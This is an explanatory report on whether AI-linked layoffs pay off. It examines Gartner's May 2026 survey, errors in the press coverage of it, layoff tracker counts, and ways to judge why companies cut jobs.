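# Do layoffs made because of AI pay off? Gartner's May 2026 survey and how to judge such cuts

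## The May 2026 report and the background to it

An AI-linked layoff is a job cut that an employer, or someone counting job cuts, connects with artificial intelligence, whether or not AI now does the work. In May 2026, *AI Layoffs Surge Across Big Tech*, an article in the American business magazine Black Enterprise, asked whether such cuts pay off. It reported that over 92,000 tech workers had lost their jobs so far that year, more than 45,000 of them in April, while Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle moved money into AI infrastructure. It also cited a survey by Gartner, which sells research and advice to company executives. In the magazine's reading, the survey suggested that American companies may be overestimating AI's ability to replace people.

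On May 5, Gartner (2026) issued a press release on its survey of large companies that were testing or already using AI agents and similar automation. About 80% of them had reduced their workforce, and the cuts were about as common at companies with high returns from the technology as at those with modest or negative returns. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who presented the findings, said, "Workforce reductions may create budget room, but they do not create return." Six days later, Fortune covered the survey in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026), which included an interview with Poitevin. She called it "shortsighted" to look only at layoffs for value from AI. Black Enterprise cited Fortune in its own account of the survey.

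Some of the wording changed as news outlets repeated it. Black Enterprise quoted Gartner's analysts, via Yahoo Finance, as warning that cutting jobs "does not create business value by itself". That sentence is not in Gartner's release. It closely resembles a paraphrase in Hale's TechRadar article, *Workforce reductions may create budget room, but they do not create return*, which said that cutting jobs may free up budget without creating business value in itself. Someone probably mistook a reporter's summary for a quotation. The error is small, but "business value" is broader and vaguer than the return Poitevin was talking about.

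### Where the layoff totals come from

The 92,000 figure comes from the *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker* on Layoffs.fyi, a website that the startup founder Roger Lee has run since 2020. The tracker covers tech layoffs made for any reason, so it doesn't measure how many people lost their jobs to AI. Lee's separate *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes every tech layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether the aim was to pay for AI investment, to replace people with AI or to respond to a market that AI had disrupted. A company can therefore appear on that list even if no AI system has taken over anyone's tasks.

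The April figure looks like a mistake. eWeek's *Tech Sector Cuts 45,800 Jobs in March* (2026) used Layoffs.fyi's data to report 45,800 layoffs for March, about 30,000 of them at the software company Oracle. IEEE ComSoc (2026), a society of communications engineers, gave the same number for the same month. In early May, TelecomLive's *Tech Layoffs cross 92,000 in April* (2026) gave that number for April instead, and Black Enterprise may have taken it from a report that already had the month wrong. The sources also disagree about the period the total covers. eWeek gave 92,272 as the figure for the first quarter, while TelecomLive gave "more than 92,000" as the running total in May. Both could be right only if tech companies had laid off almost nobody in April, which was not the case.

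Even the March number is uncertain. TechRadar's *New figures show March 2026 was the worst month* also relied on Layoffs.fyi but gave a different figure, a little over 38,000, perhaps because Lee adds cuts to the site as he learns of them.

Two other counts give context for these figures. TrueUp, a job search platform, tracks people affected by reported layoffs at tech companies. According to *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026), its total includes announced cuts that companies have not completed, and non-technical jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the cuts that US-based employers announce. The spring figures for both come from CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). The latest Layoffs.fyi total comes from Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026),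 and the latest Challenger total from *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

| Tracker | March 2026 | April 2026 | Total for 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | 45,800 | – | 123,305 (early September) |
| TrueUp | almost 50,000 | about 18,600 | 196,349 (October 23) |
| Challenger, tech sector only | 52,050 for January to March together | 33,361 | 178,450 (end of November) |

Neither April count is close to 45,000. The trackers also differ on whether 2026 has been a worse year than 2025. Layoffs.fyi counted 122,549 tech layoffs in 2025, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*, and its 2026 count had passed that by early September. TrueUp counted about 246,000 in 2025, twice as many, and its 2026 count had not reached that by late October. Challenger's count of tech cuts through November was up 16% from a year earlier.

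Outside tech, by contrast, announced job cuts fell. Blumenfeld reports that US employers across all industries announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts had been unusually high the year before. Tech accounted for about a quarter of all cuts announced in 2026, so tech news alone gives too dark a picture of the overall job market.

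### The reasoning behind the cuts

IT Brief New Zealand describes a common boardroom assumption that once a company has AI in place, cutting staff will quickly improve the economics of the investment. This assumption has three steps.

1. AI does part of the work that employees do now.
2. The company therefore needs fewer employees.
3. The payroll it saves comes to more than the AI costs.

Each step can fail while the one before it holds.

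An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A simple chatbot tells a customer how to ask for a refund, whereas an agent might look up the order, check it against the refund policy, send the money and write to the customer. Intelligent automation combines AI with fixed rules. For instance, AI might read the supplier's name and the amount from a scanned invoice, after which a fixed rule approves payment if the invoice matches an order. Gartner calls a company in which agents and other automation act with growing independence an "autonomous business", and its survey covered companies moving towards this.

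Many plans run into trouble at the second step, because the time saved is usually spread across several people. Suppose an AI tool saves each of twenty support staff 5% of the week. The company has gained one full-time employee's hours, but each person still has 95% of their old work to do. To turn the saving into a job cut, a manager has to redistribute the tasks among nineteen people, which may be impossible if the twenty have different skills or work different shifts. In *Why Your Headcount Strategy Matters More Than AI Downsizing*, Gartner puts the effect on headcount of AI investments that mainly help individual employees at 0% to 3%, often at the low end.

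Rising demand can also keep AI from reducing the number of workers a company needs. Angelo cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who expects AI to lead to more jobs because of the Jevons paradox. This is the nineteenth-century observation that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper steam power. Similarly, if AI makes software cheaper to write, customers may order so much more of it that a software company needs as many programmers as before. The size of this effect depends on the business. A payroll department, for example, won't have more payslips to issue just because each one costs less to produce.

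A company that needs fewer people can shrink its workforce without layoffs. It can rely on attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. It can also pay people to leave, as Microsoft did in April 2026 when it offered voluntary retirement to about 7% of its US workforce. Both are slower than a layoff and give the company less say over who leaves.

Gartner (2025) reported that nearly two-thirds of large public organizations announced cost-cutting efforts between 2023 and mid-2025, most of them in three or more rounds, and that they often failed to lower their operating expenses. These efforts were not all layoffs and were not necessarily connected with AI, but they suggest that an announced saving may not lower a company's total costs.

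### Return on investment and budget room

Return on investment, or ROI, is the gain from an investment minus its cost, divided by its cost. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for an AI system, including all running costs, and the system brings in or saves $1.2 million. The $200,000 difference, divided by the $1 million cost, gives an ROI of 20%.

Suppose the $1.2 million is the pay of twelve employees, at $100,000 each, whom the company has let go. If the AI system does their work, the ROI is still 20%. But if orders had fallen and the company would have let the same twelve people go without AI, the system has saved nothing, and the ROI on the $1 million spent is minus 100%. Payroll falls by $1.2 million in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a quick look at the accounts which one applies.

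The budget room in Poitevin's remark is money freed by a smaller payroll, which is not by itself a return on AI. A company may still want that money to pay for something else. Meta's head of personnel wrote in an April memo, quoted by Fortune (2026), that job cuts would help "offset the other investments we're making". A cut made for that purpose can succeed even if AI takes over none of the work, but it is then a way of financing AI, and the AI may or may not earn anything.

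ROI also doesn't depend on where a gain comes from. The same company could keep its twelve employees and use the system to help them serve more customers. If that added $1.2 million to profit before the cost of the system, the ROI would again be 20%. Gartner uses the term "people amplification" for using AI to help employees do more instead of replacing them. According to Angelo, the survey found that the companies with the highest gains were the ones doing this.

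Replacing workers is not always easy to distinguish from making them more productive. If a tool makes each member of a team a quarter more productive, four people can do what five did before, and the manager can use the same tool to take on more work or to cut a job. Black Enterprise quotes a figure from a study it does not name, that nearly 79% of observed AI use augments workers. This is weak evidence of how many jobs are safe, because it describes how people use the tools and employers decide afterwards what to do with the time saved.

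### Who needs the answer

Executives need it because they have spent heavily on AI and most cannot yet point to the results they planned for. Only 3% of organizations say they have reached their productivity and savings goals from AI, according to Gartner research covered in October in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026). A layoff, by contrast, shows up in the accounts within months, and Poitevin says that many CEOs use layoffs to demonstrate quick returns. The practice had not gone away by December 1, when *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reported further Gartner research indicating that many AI initiatives are funded by workforce reductions. This reverses the three steps, because the company gives up the employees before it finds out whether AI can do their work. If AI cannot, the company may no longer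 have the people who knew how to do the work.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Angelo reports that by May 2026 Amodei had stepped back from that forecast and was saying that AI could augment work, though he warned that the speed of change might still cause great disruption. Employees whose jobs are at risk can also use the three steps, and can fairly ask their employer which of them it has evidence for.

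Investors have to judge how much of a promised saving will turn into profit. When Meta announced its spring cuts, Bank of America projected savings of $7 billion to $8 billion a year. The Next Web attributed the company's flat share price to investors already expecting the cuts to pay for faster AI development. But eWeek reported that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft together were due to spend $674 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, more than double the 2024 figure. Gartner expects spending on AI agent software alone to rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $376.3 billion in 2027. Payroll savings can cover only a small part of this spending, and the rest will have to come from what the AI itself earns or saves.

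## What Gartner's survey found and how much it can show

### The survey and its results

Gartner surveyed 350 business executives worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. Their organizations had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were piloting or using at least one of AI agents, intelligent automation or autonomous technologies. Some companies may have qualified with software that most people wouldn't call AI, because Gartner lists robotic process automation and digital twins among the technologies behind autonomous business. Robotic process automation is software that repeats fixed steps, such as copying figures from one program into another, and digital twins are computer models that follow the state of a real machine or building.

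About 80% of them reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same for those with higher ROI as for those with modest or negative results. The press release contains no other figures on cuts or returns, so the other figures come from journalists who interviewed Helen Poitevin or used Gartner's full report.

The journalists' figures for the size of the cuts differ. The technology magazine CIO, in *AI-driven layoffs aren’t making business sense* (2026), put the average reduction "between 1% and 15%". An average is a single number, so this range may be the answer band that most executives chose, or the spread of averages across several kinds of company. Computerworld, in *AI-led job cuts don’t always mean stronger ROI* (2026), reported cuts of up to 20%. Tse (2026), in *40% of services will be AI-augmented by 2028*, gave figures from the full report by type of business practice: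 14% for what Gartner calls augmented management and autonomous operations, and 20% for the "programmable economy", roughly trade that software carries out under coded rules. Computerworld's 20% could be this last figure rather than the largest cut at any one company.

Poitevin told CIO that Gartner did not find the largest cuts at the companies with the most ROI, although one would expect those companies to be able to cut the most. "There seems to be no link between laying people off and getting ROI," she said. She told Computerworld that labor reduction is "not the best" measure of ROI and pointed to revenue, growth and time to market instead. She said companies that look only to the workforce for value tend to be "laggards". In the interview with Angelo, she called the cuts "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts".

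An outsider can't check most of these statements, because Gartner has not made the following public:

- the questionnaire, including what it asked about cuts and over what period
- the number of companies in each ROI group, and the exact share of each group that cut staff
- the definition of ROI, and the line between "higher" and "modest"
- how it found the 350 executives
- the full report, *AI Layoffs Aren't Paying Off; People Amplification Is*, which is for clients only.

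### What counts as a workforce reduction

The headline of Gartner's release refers to "AI layoffs", but the survey result is about "workforce reductions", which can include attrition. In a separate survey of 321 customer service leaders in September and October 2025, Gartner (2026) found that 63% were shrinking their frontline staff gradually through attrition. Only 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to make them by early 2027. This survey covered customer service departments rather than whole companies, but the two surveys took place at about the same time. If large companies in general behave like these departments, many of the 80% never dismissed anyone because of AI.

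It is also unclear whether AI caused the reductions. In its release, Gartner said only that companies using the technology had reduced their workforces. Computerworld described the lower headcount as "a result of AI initiatives". Angelo wrote that many companies had cut staff "irrespective of AI adoption" and, in the next sentence, that they had cut jobs "due to automation". The survey can't show that cuts happened irrespective of adoption, because it included no companies that hadn't adopted the technology.

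Other Gartner figures suggest that AI caused only a small part of all layoffs in 2025. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* attributes less than 1% of the layoffs announced in the first half of the year to AI productivity. McDaniel (2026), who advises supply chain executives for Gartner, put the share attributable to AI at about 10% for the second half in *Advancing the Mind, Body and Soul of Sentient Operations*.

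These low figures don't contradict the 80%, because they are shares of layoffs and the 80% is a share of companies. Each company counts once in Gartner's 80%, however many jobs it cut. If 100 companies lay off 8,000 people between them, and 80 of those companies each let ten people go because of AI, then 80% of the companies have made AI-linked cuts, but only 800 of the layoffs, or 10%, are linked to AI.

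Two other 80% figures from Gartner are easy to confuse with this one, but neither is the share of companies that cut jobs. McDaniel cites a survey in which eight in ten executives expected autonomous business to become dominant by 2030. In the customer service survey, 80% of leaders reported pressure to make workforce changes.

### Errors in the coverage

Black Enterprise misquoted Gartner and also misreported the main result. It wrote that nearly 80% of companies that had reduced headcount "did not experience higher ROI gains" than companies with modest or no cuts. The 80% figure is the share of surveyed organizations that had cut staff. Gartner did not publish what share of them had poor returns.

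To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of the 350 companies report high ROI and that exactly 80% of the companies in each ROI group have cut staff.

| | Cut staff | Did not cut staff | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ROI | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Modest or negative ROI | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Total | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Share with high ROI | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

Of the 280 companies that cut staff, 80 (28.6%) have high ROI. Of the 70 that did not, 20 (also 28.6%) have high ROI. If 200 companies had reported high ROI instead of 100, the share would be 57.1% in both groups, and 80% of the companies would still have cut staff. So the 80% figure doesn't show how many of the companies that cut jobs did well or badly.

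On the correct reading, knowing that one of these companies has cut staff doesn't help an investor guess whether its AI is paying off. That is useful to know because executives often present cuts as a sign that it is. But the same numbers aren't evidence that companies that cut did worse, since in this example they did exactly as well as the others.

Black Enterprise also drew a conclusion about "corporate America" from a worldwide survey for which Gartner gave no separate American figures. The publication presented the result alongside layoffs at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, although Poitevin told CIO that technology companies are a different case. She said most of their layoffs had more to do with large shifts in strategy and spending towards AI as a product than with replacing employees.

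Other accounts contain different mistakes. Angelo reported Poitevin as saying that the companies with high ROI were not the ones that reported AI-related workforce reductions, and then gave the nearly equal reduction rates. If both statements are about the same cuts, they conflict, because at a rate of about 80% in each group, most high-ROI companies had reduced their workforce.

The newspaper column *'AI Won’t Take Your Job' and Other Things CEOs Say Before the Layoffs* (Zepeda, 2026) claimed that the companies that cut the most had nearly the same financial returns as those that cut the least, and that some of those that cut less did better. Gartner's release supports neither claim, because it compares how many companies cut staff, regardless of how much they cut, and it covers returns on technology rather than companies' financial results.

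IT Pro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI* described AI and automation as "not delivering any ROI as yet", although one of the groups Gartner compared was companies reporting higher ROI. Hale inferred from the equal rates that AI agents are not a key driver of job cuts. That doesn't follow either, because companies may have cut staff expecting AI to do the work and found out only later whether it could. AI would then have driven the cuts in both groups, even where it disappointed.

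### How large a difference the survey could have missed

Gartner calls the rates "nearly equal" but doesn't give them. Even if they were exactly equal among the 350 companies that answered, they might differ among large companies in general, because a sample that small can differ from the whole group by chance. If 80% of all such companies have cut staff, a random sample of 175 (half of 350) should contain about 140 that did, but it could easily contain 134 or 147.

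Statisticians express this uncertainty as a margin of error. If Gartner repeated the survey many times with new random samples, the difference it found between the two groups would fall within the 95% margin of the true difference about 95 times in 100. Where *p* is the share that cut staff and the groups contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ companies, the margin is approximately

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂ ).

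With *p* at 80%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If each group has 175 companies, the square root is 0.043, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. The group sizes in the table are assumptions because Gartner has not released the real ones.

| Assumed sizes of the two ROI groups | 95% margin on the difference in cut rates |
|---|---|
| 175 and 175 | 8.4 points |
| 100 and 250 | 9.3 points |
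| 70 and 280 | 10.5 points |

With two groups of 175 companies and identical survey results, the true rates could plausibly be 84% and 76%, with either group higher. Gartner would have needed about 1,370 companies in each group to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 3 points.

Someone deciding whether to cut staff needs the reverse comparison, between how often companies get high returns when they cut and when they don't. The survey is even weaker on this, because if 80% of the companies cut staff, only about 70 did not. In the invented counts above, 28.6% of both groups have high ROI, and the margin of error on the difference is 11.8 points. The survey could therefore have shown no difference even if the true shares were 31% among companies that cut and 19% among those that did not, or if companies that kept their staff had a similar advantage.

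Poitevin's statement that there is no link is therefore too strong for the evidence Gartner has published. Although a very large difference is unlikely, a smaller one that would still matter to a board is plausible. The full report may contain more precise results.

These margins also hold only if Gartner picked companies at random from all those that qualified. If it mostly surveyed its own clients, or if executives with a success to report were more likely to answer, the results could be off by more than the margin, and a larger sample would not have corrected the error.

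### How executives judged their returns

Executives reported the survey's ROI figures themselves. Some will have approved the spending and so have reason to think well of it, while others may have guessed. Random mistakes in these reports make companies with high returns and the rest look more alike than they are. Suppose that 90% of companies with truly high returns have cut staff, against 70% of the rest, and that three in ten companies in each reported group of 175 belong in the other. Then 84% of the group reporting high returns would have cut staff (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70%), against 76% of the other group. The real gap of 20 points would shrink to 8, which is small enough to be due to chance.

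It also matters whether executives counted saved pay as part of the return. If they did, companies that cut staff should have reported higher ROI almost automatically. Equal results would then be real evidence against layoffs, because they would suggest that the cuts had costs that cancelled out the savings or that the savings were too small to notice. If executives left saved pay out, the survey can't show whether the cuts saved money, and equal results would be almost no evidence against layoffs. Without the questionnaire, we can't tell which case applies.

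Gartner's own use of "return on investment" (ROI) adds to the doubt. In its advice on headcount strategy, Gartner reserves the term for AI that transforms whole processes or teams. It calls the benefit of tools that help individual employees "return on employee", and the benefit of new products and markets "return on the future". Gartner expects redesigned processes to typically allow job cuts of up to 10%, and up to 50% in exceptional cases such as highly automated call centers. Creating new products and markets can remove as many as 30% of existing roles but may add just as many. The survey may have counted all three benefits as ROI, which would mix companies that had very different reasons to cut, or only the first, which would leave out much of what AI might bring in.

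Finally, ROI on AI and profit can move in different directions. In the earlier example of a company whose orders had fallen, the $1 million AI system saved nothing, so its ROI was minus 100%. But payroll fell by $1.2 million, more than the system cost. In Gartner's survey, the company would count as one that cut staff and had a negative return, although its shareholders might be pleased with the cut. CIO also reports that layoffs may bring short-term gains in profit.

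### The size and timing of the cuts

The 80% includes any company that cut staff, whether by 1% or 20%. The published result would look the same if the high-ROI companies had cut 12% on average and the others 3%. Poitevin said that the companies with the most ROI were not the ones cutting the most, which suggests that Gartner also compared the size of the cuts, but it has released no figures on this.

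If most of the cuts were small, as she told Angelo, it is no surprise that they had little visible effect on returns. A 1% cut is unlikely to turn a failing AI project into a good one or to ruin a successful one. The survey shows even less about very deep cuts. In February 2026, according to CIO, the financial technology company Block announced that it would lay off 40% of its employees, twice the largest reduction reported from Gartner's survey.

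Many of the cuts may also have been too recent to judge. A company that lets an employee go usually spends money before it saves any. If the employee cost $100,000 a year and received $50,000 in severance, the company needs six months to break even. If that employee left at the start of July 2025, the company was still $25,000 behind at the end of September, when Gartner's survey period closed. The damage can also be slow to appear, since customers may take months to leave over poor service. Some companies in the survey were still only piloting the AI, so neither it nor the cuts had much time to produce results.

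### Cause and effect

Even a precise survey with perfect measures of ROI would have trouble showing how cuts affect returns, because returns can also affect cuts. A company may cut staff because its AI works well and it needs fewer people, or because its AI has earned nothing and it needs money to keep paying for it. If 80% of companies with successful AI and 80% of those with unsuccessful AI cut staff, Gartner would find equal rates even though the two groups made cuts for very different reasons.

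There is good evidence that many companies cut for the second reason. Woollacott reports that 54% of businesses with at least $250 million in annual revenue plan to fund AI by cutting costs and reducing selling, general and administrative staff (roughly, sales and office jobs). A quarter had already found money for AI by saving on headcount or consultants, while only 4% were paying for it with savings from AI they already had. These figures cover a different group of companies at a later date, but they suggest that cuts often come before returns and don't depend on them.

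To know whether a cut paid off, one would need to know how the same company would have done without it. Nobody can observe this, and comparing the company with others can mislead. For example, a retailer with falling sales might cut staff and have an ROI of 5% on its AI, when it would have had minus 10% without the cut. If a growing competitor cuts nobody and also has an ROI of 5%, the comparison shows no benefit from cutting, although the cut improved the retailer's ROI by 15 percentage points. A comparison can also make a harmful cut look good. A strong company might cut staff and report an ROI of 20%, when it would have earned 30% by keeping the people who understood the work.

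The roughly 70 companies that did not cut jobs may be a poor comparison for another reason. Four out of five companies made cuts, so those that didn't are likely to be unusual. They may have been growing too fast to spare anyone, operating in countries where dismissals are expensive, or only a few weeks into a pilot. Any of these could affect their returns.

Researchers can better estimate what would have happened without the layoffs by following companies over time and matching each one that cuts staff with a similar one that does not. They would need to know how both were doing before the cut. Nothing in Gartner's release suggests that it had such data, and a single round of questions in one quarter could not have supplied much of it. So the survey does not show whether layoffs raise returns. It is better evidence that companies made cuts about as often where their technology was disappointing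 as where it was doing well. This gives a board good reason to doubt the claim that competitors' AI must be working because they are cutting jobs.

### Does amplification cause higher returns?

Gartner also attributes higher returns to people amplification, which in its release means investing in skills, roles and new ways of organizing work. Poitevin told Computerworld that organizations with higher returns were more likely to train staff to use AI tools, tie hiring and performance criteria to AI skills, and plan new career paths for people whose work would change.

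This may well be true, but Gartner published less evidence for it than for its findings on layoffs. Gartner gives an overall rate for layoffs, but its release gives no numbers for amplification, so a reader can't tell whether 90% of high-ROI companies invested in training against 30% of the others, or 55% against 45%. A long questionnaire would also make chance findings more likely. If Gartner asked about twenty practices unrelated to returns, it should expect about one of them to pass the usual statistical test by luck.

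The survey can't separate cause from effect for training any better than it can for layoffs. A company that earns good returns from AI has more money for training and more reason to spend it. A well-run company may be better at both choosing software and developing its staff, without either causing the other. The same executive also reported on both returns and training, so an enthusiast for AI might rate both generously. The survey is therefore too weak to show that training creates returns or that layoffs don't. Gartner infers the first from a difference in training and the second from the lack of a difference in layoffs.

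Cutting jobs and amplifying people are also less distinct than the title of Gartner's report suggests. If about 80% of the high-ROI companies had reduced their workforce, most of the companies that Gartner cites as examples of amplification had probably done both. Perhaps they used attrition in one department while training people in another. Poitevin's remark about "laggards" fits this, because she was describing companies that look *only* to the workforce for savings. To test her idea, Gartner would have to publish separate returns for companies that cut and trained, only cut, only trained, or did neither. Only about 70 companies did not cut at all, so the last two groups would be very small.

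### Gartner's interests and the age of the answers

Gartner earns money by advising executives on AI. Its release describes the company as "the indispensable partner" to top executives as they carry out AI strategies, and mentions its AI tool, AskGartner. Its advice on headcount strategy comes with a form for contacting Gartner about a "talent strategy". Gartner stands to gain more advisory work from a finding that companies should keep investing in AI, but need new skills, roles and operating models to get a return on it, than from a finding that most companies should spend less on AI.

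Gartner's commercial interest does not show that its figures are wrong, and that interest does not lie entirely in discouraging layoffs. Gartner also advises clients on how to reduce headcount and describes cost-cutting as "non-negotiable" for many leaders, so its result on cut rates is not especially convenient for it. There is more reason for caution about the amplification claim, because Gartner helps companies do what it recommends there and has kept the supporting numbers for paying clients.

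The release also includes a forecast that autonomous business will create more jobs than it removes by 2028 or 2029. Executives' answers about their own companies in 2025 can't confirm that forecast, and a reader who doubts it can still accept the survey's figures.

Gartner issued the press release more than seven months after the survey period ended, and the answers are now more than a year old. They predate the AI models of 2026, so they describe companies' results with weaker tools than those now on sale. A company that found in 2025 that AI could not do the work of the people it had let go might get a different result today. But better models don't automatically bring better returns. In the research that Moore covered, the October 2026 figure for organizations meeting their AI goals was 3%.

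## Finding out why the jobs were cut

Gartner's survey grouped companies that had cut staff for very different reasons. Anyone judging a single AI-linked layoff first has to find out why the company made it, because the reason determines what counts as paying off. Suppose a company lets 100 people go and its payroll falls by $10 million a year.

| Why the company cut the jobs | What has to be true for the cut to have paid |
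|---|---|
| Replacement: AI already does the work | The savings exceed the cost of the AI and the severance, and the work is still good enough |
| Anticipation: the company expects AI to do the work later | AI takes over before the unfinished work costs more than the company saves |
| Funding: the company wants the money for AI infrastructure | The money is worth more to the company than the work it gave up |
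| AI washing: the cut has ordinary causes and AI is only the label | The company can do without the work, however well or badly its AI performs |

One round of layoffs can have several of these reasons. A company might replace 40 support staff with an AI agent and dismiss 60 managers because sales have fallen. Giving a single reason for all 100 cuts would then be wrong for some of them.

### Replacement

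The best evidence that AI replaced employees is a record of how many of their tasks it was already handling before they left. This is much stronger evidence than a software contract or a promising pilot. For example, in a support department that receives 50,000 requests a month, a manager might show that an AI agent was already resolving 20,000 of them and that few of those customers had to write again.

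The total number of requests matters too. If it fell from 50,000 to 30,000 because the company lost customers, the department would need fewer people with or without AI. Spending on contractors is also worth checking, since the company may have moved the work to a cheaper country and attributed the job cuts to AI.

NewsNation reported that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said AI had let the company eliminate thousands of support jobs. But it can be hard to establish whether AI replaced workers, even when only a few jobs are cut. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting software from a company called Datavant. The nurses worked in utilization review, checking whether a patient's care is necessary and meets the insurer's rules. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes the dispute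 that followed. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which under their contract would require managers to meet with the union. Hospital leaders called this "misleading". Datavant advertises AI tools, but Montefiore did not make clear which product it was using.

The order of events is consistent with the software having replaced workers, and each side had a reason to describe the software as it did. Knowing how many reviews the software completes without a nurse would largely settle whether it replaced them.

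### Anticipation

Companies that cut jobs in anticipation of AI's effects tend to write about AI in the future tense. In *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, points out that the headline blames AI, but the company says it expects AI to cover the work. He says these companies are "just hoping" that it will.

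In November 2026 the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. Nobody knows yet whether the cuts will pay off, because most of the automation is still unproven. The long schedule limits the risk. If the technology disappoints in 2028, the company can keep its remaining staff, whereas a company that makes all its cuts at the start has to hire again or leave work undone.

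Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of CEOs expected AI and automation to reduce headcount within two years, by however small an amount. Only 32% of executives thought their organizations were good at combining human work with AI. In its list of workplace trends for the year, Gartner (2026) warned that companies were asking managers to cut staff in expectation of AI returns that might never come.

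A board considering such a cut can ask what the AI must be able to do, by what date, and who will do the work until then. If management can't answer the last question, its savings forecast is probably too high.

### Funding

When a company cuts jobs to pay for AI, its spending plans show capital expenditure rising as payroll falls. Many of the jobs it cuts may involve work that its AI doesn't do.

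Meta, the best-known case, announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, roughly 8,000 jobs, to help offset its other investments. It forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $145 billion for 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure, according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company*. Bank of America estimated that the cuts would save $7 billion to $8 billion a year, which is between 5% and 7% of that spending. The estimate works out at nearly $1 million per job, so it probably includes more than the pay of the people who left.

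Meta's savings were so small compared with its spending that it could probably have built the same data centers without the layoffs. If so, the data centers' earnings are not a return on the layoffs, and the fair test is whether the work of those 8,000 people was worth less than the money Meta saved. If a company had no other way to raise the money, the layoffs would make the investment possible, and some of its returns should be credited to them.

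Gartner's estimates can obscure cases like Meta's. Gartner tells clients that 79% of "AI layoffs" have been unrelated to AI, but then describes them as companies moving people and budgets towards AI products and services. Many of those would count as funding cuts in this report. They are unrelated to AI only in the sense that AI did not take over the work.

### AI washing

AI washing means blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were doing this with layoffs they would have made anyway. He added that AI was also really displacing some jobs, and that he didn't know the proportions.

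The usual hidden cause is earlier over-hiring, and a company's past accounts can reveal it. For example, a company might have grown from 10,000 to 16,000 employees between 2020 and 2022 while its sales rose by only a fifth. If it now cuts 3,000 jobs, it still has more staff relative to its sales than in 2020, so over-hiring is enough to explain the cut. Falling sales, a lost contract or a recent merger can explain a cut equally well. Comparing the jobs cut with what the company's AI does also helps, because AI that writes code does not do the work of recruiters.

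Clear proof that AI was not the real reason for job cuts is rare, because a company would have to admit that the reason it gave was not the real one. Amazon came close in October 2025. It announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts while increasing its investment in AI, and many people assumed AI was the cause. Within days, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet. He said that years of fast growth had left the company with too many people and too many layers of management. This is a documented case of cuts with an ordinary cause being attributed to AI, at least as much by the press as by Amazon.

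Companies themselves have a motive to blame AI for job cuts. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that investors respond better to this explanation than to companies admitting weak demand or excessive hiring, as Lichtenberg reported. But Oxford Economics only "suspects" that some companies do this, and it doesn't estimate how many.

### How Challenger counts cuts attributed to AI

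Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the most widely quoted count of announced job cuts. Its researchers collect the announcements from public statements and government filings. They assign each cut to one reason, such as AI, restructuring or economic conditions, based on what the employer says, and don't try to verify it.

They use a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", when an employer gives new technology as the main reason for cuts but only hints at AI. The 12 jobs at Montefiore went there. They counted a 7% reduction at the payments company Visa as AI. Visa had announced it as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. That wording suggests Visa was anticipating changes from AI, so the AI category isn't limited to jobs that AI has already taken over.

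The timing can also mislead. Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the full announced figure even when a company will spread the cuts over several years (*Challenger Report August 2026*, 2026). In November 2026 employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, up from 1,265 in October. Blumenfeld reports that announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier. The company's plan for 2030 probably accounts for most of the Ohio figure, and perhaps for much of the AI figure too. If so, people still hold many of the jobs counted as AI cuts in November.

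Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the latest total for 2026: 142,393 cuts attributed to AI from January through November, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Most other totals in the press are correct for earlier dates.

| Months of 2026 covered | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–June | 101,743 | 23% |
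| January–July | 112,713 | 24% |
| January–August | 116,175 | 22% |
| January–October | 121,401 | 20% |
| January–November | 142,393 | 21% |

News stories often give outdated totals. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) appeared on October 19 but gave the total only through July. Other stories give the total since 2023, when Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts. That total is now 214,218.

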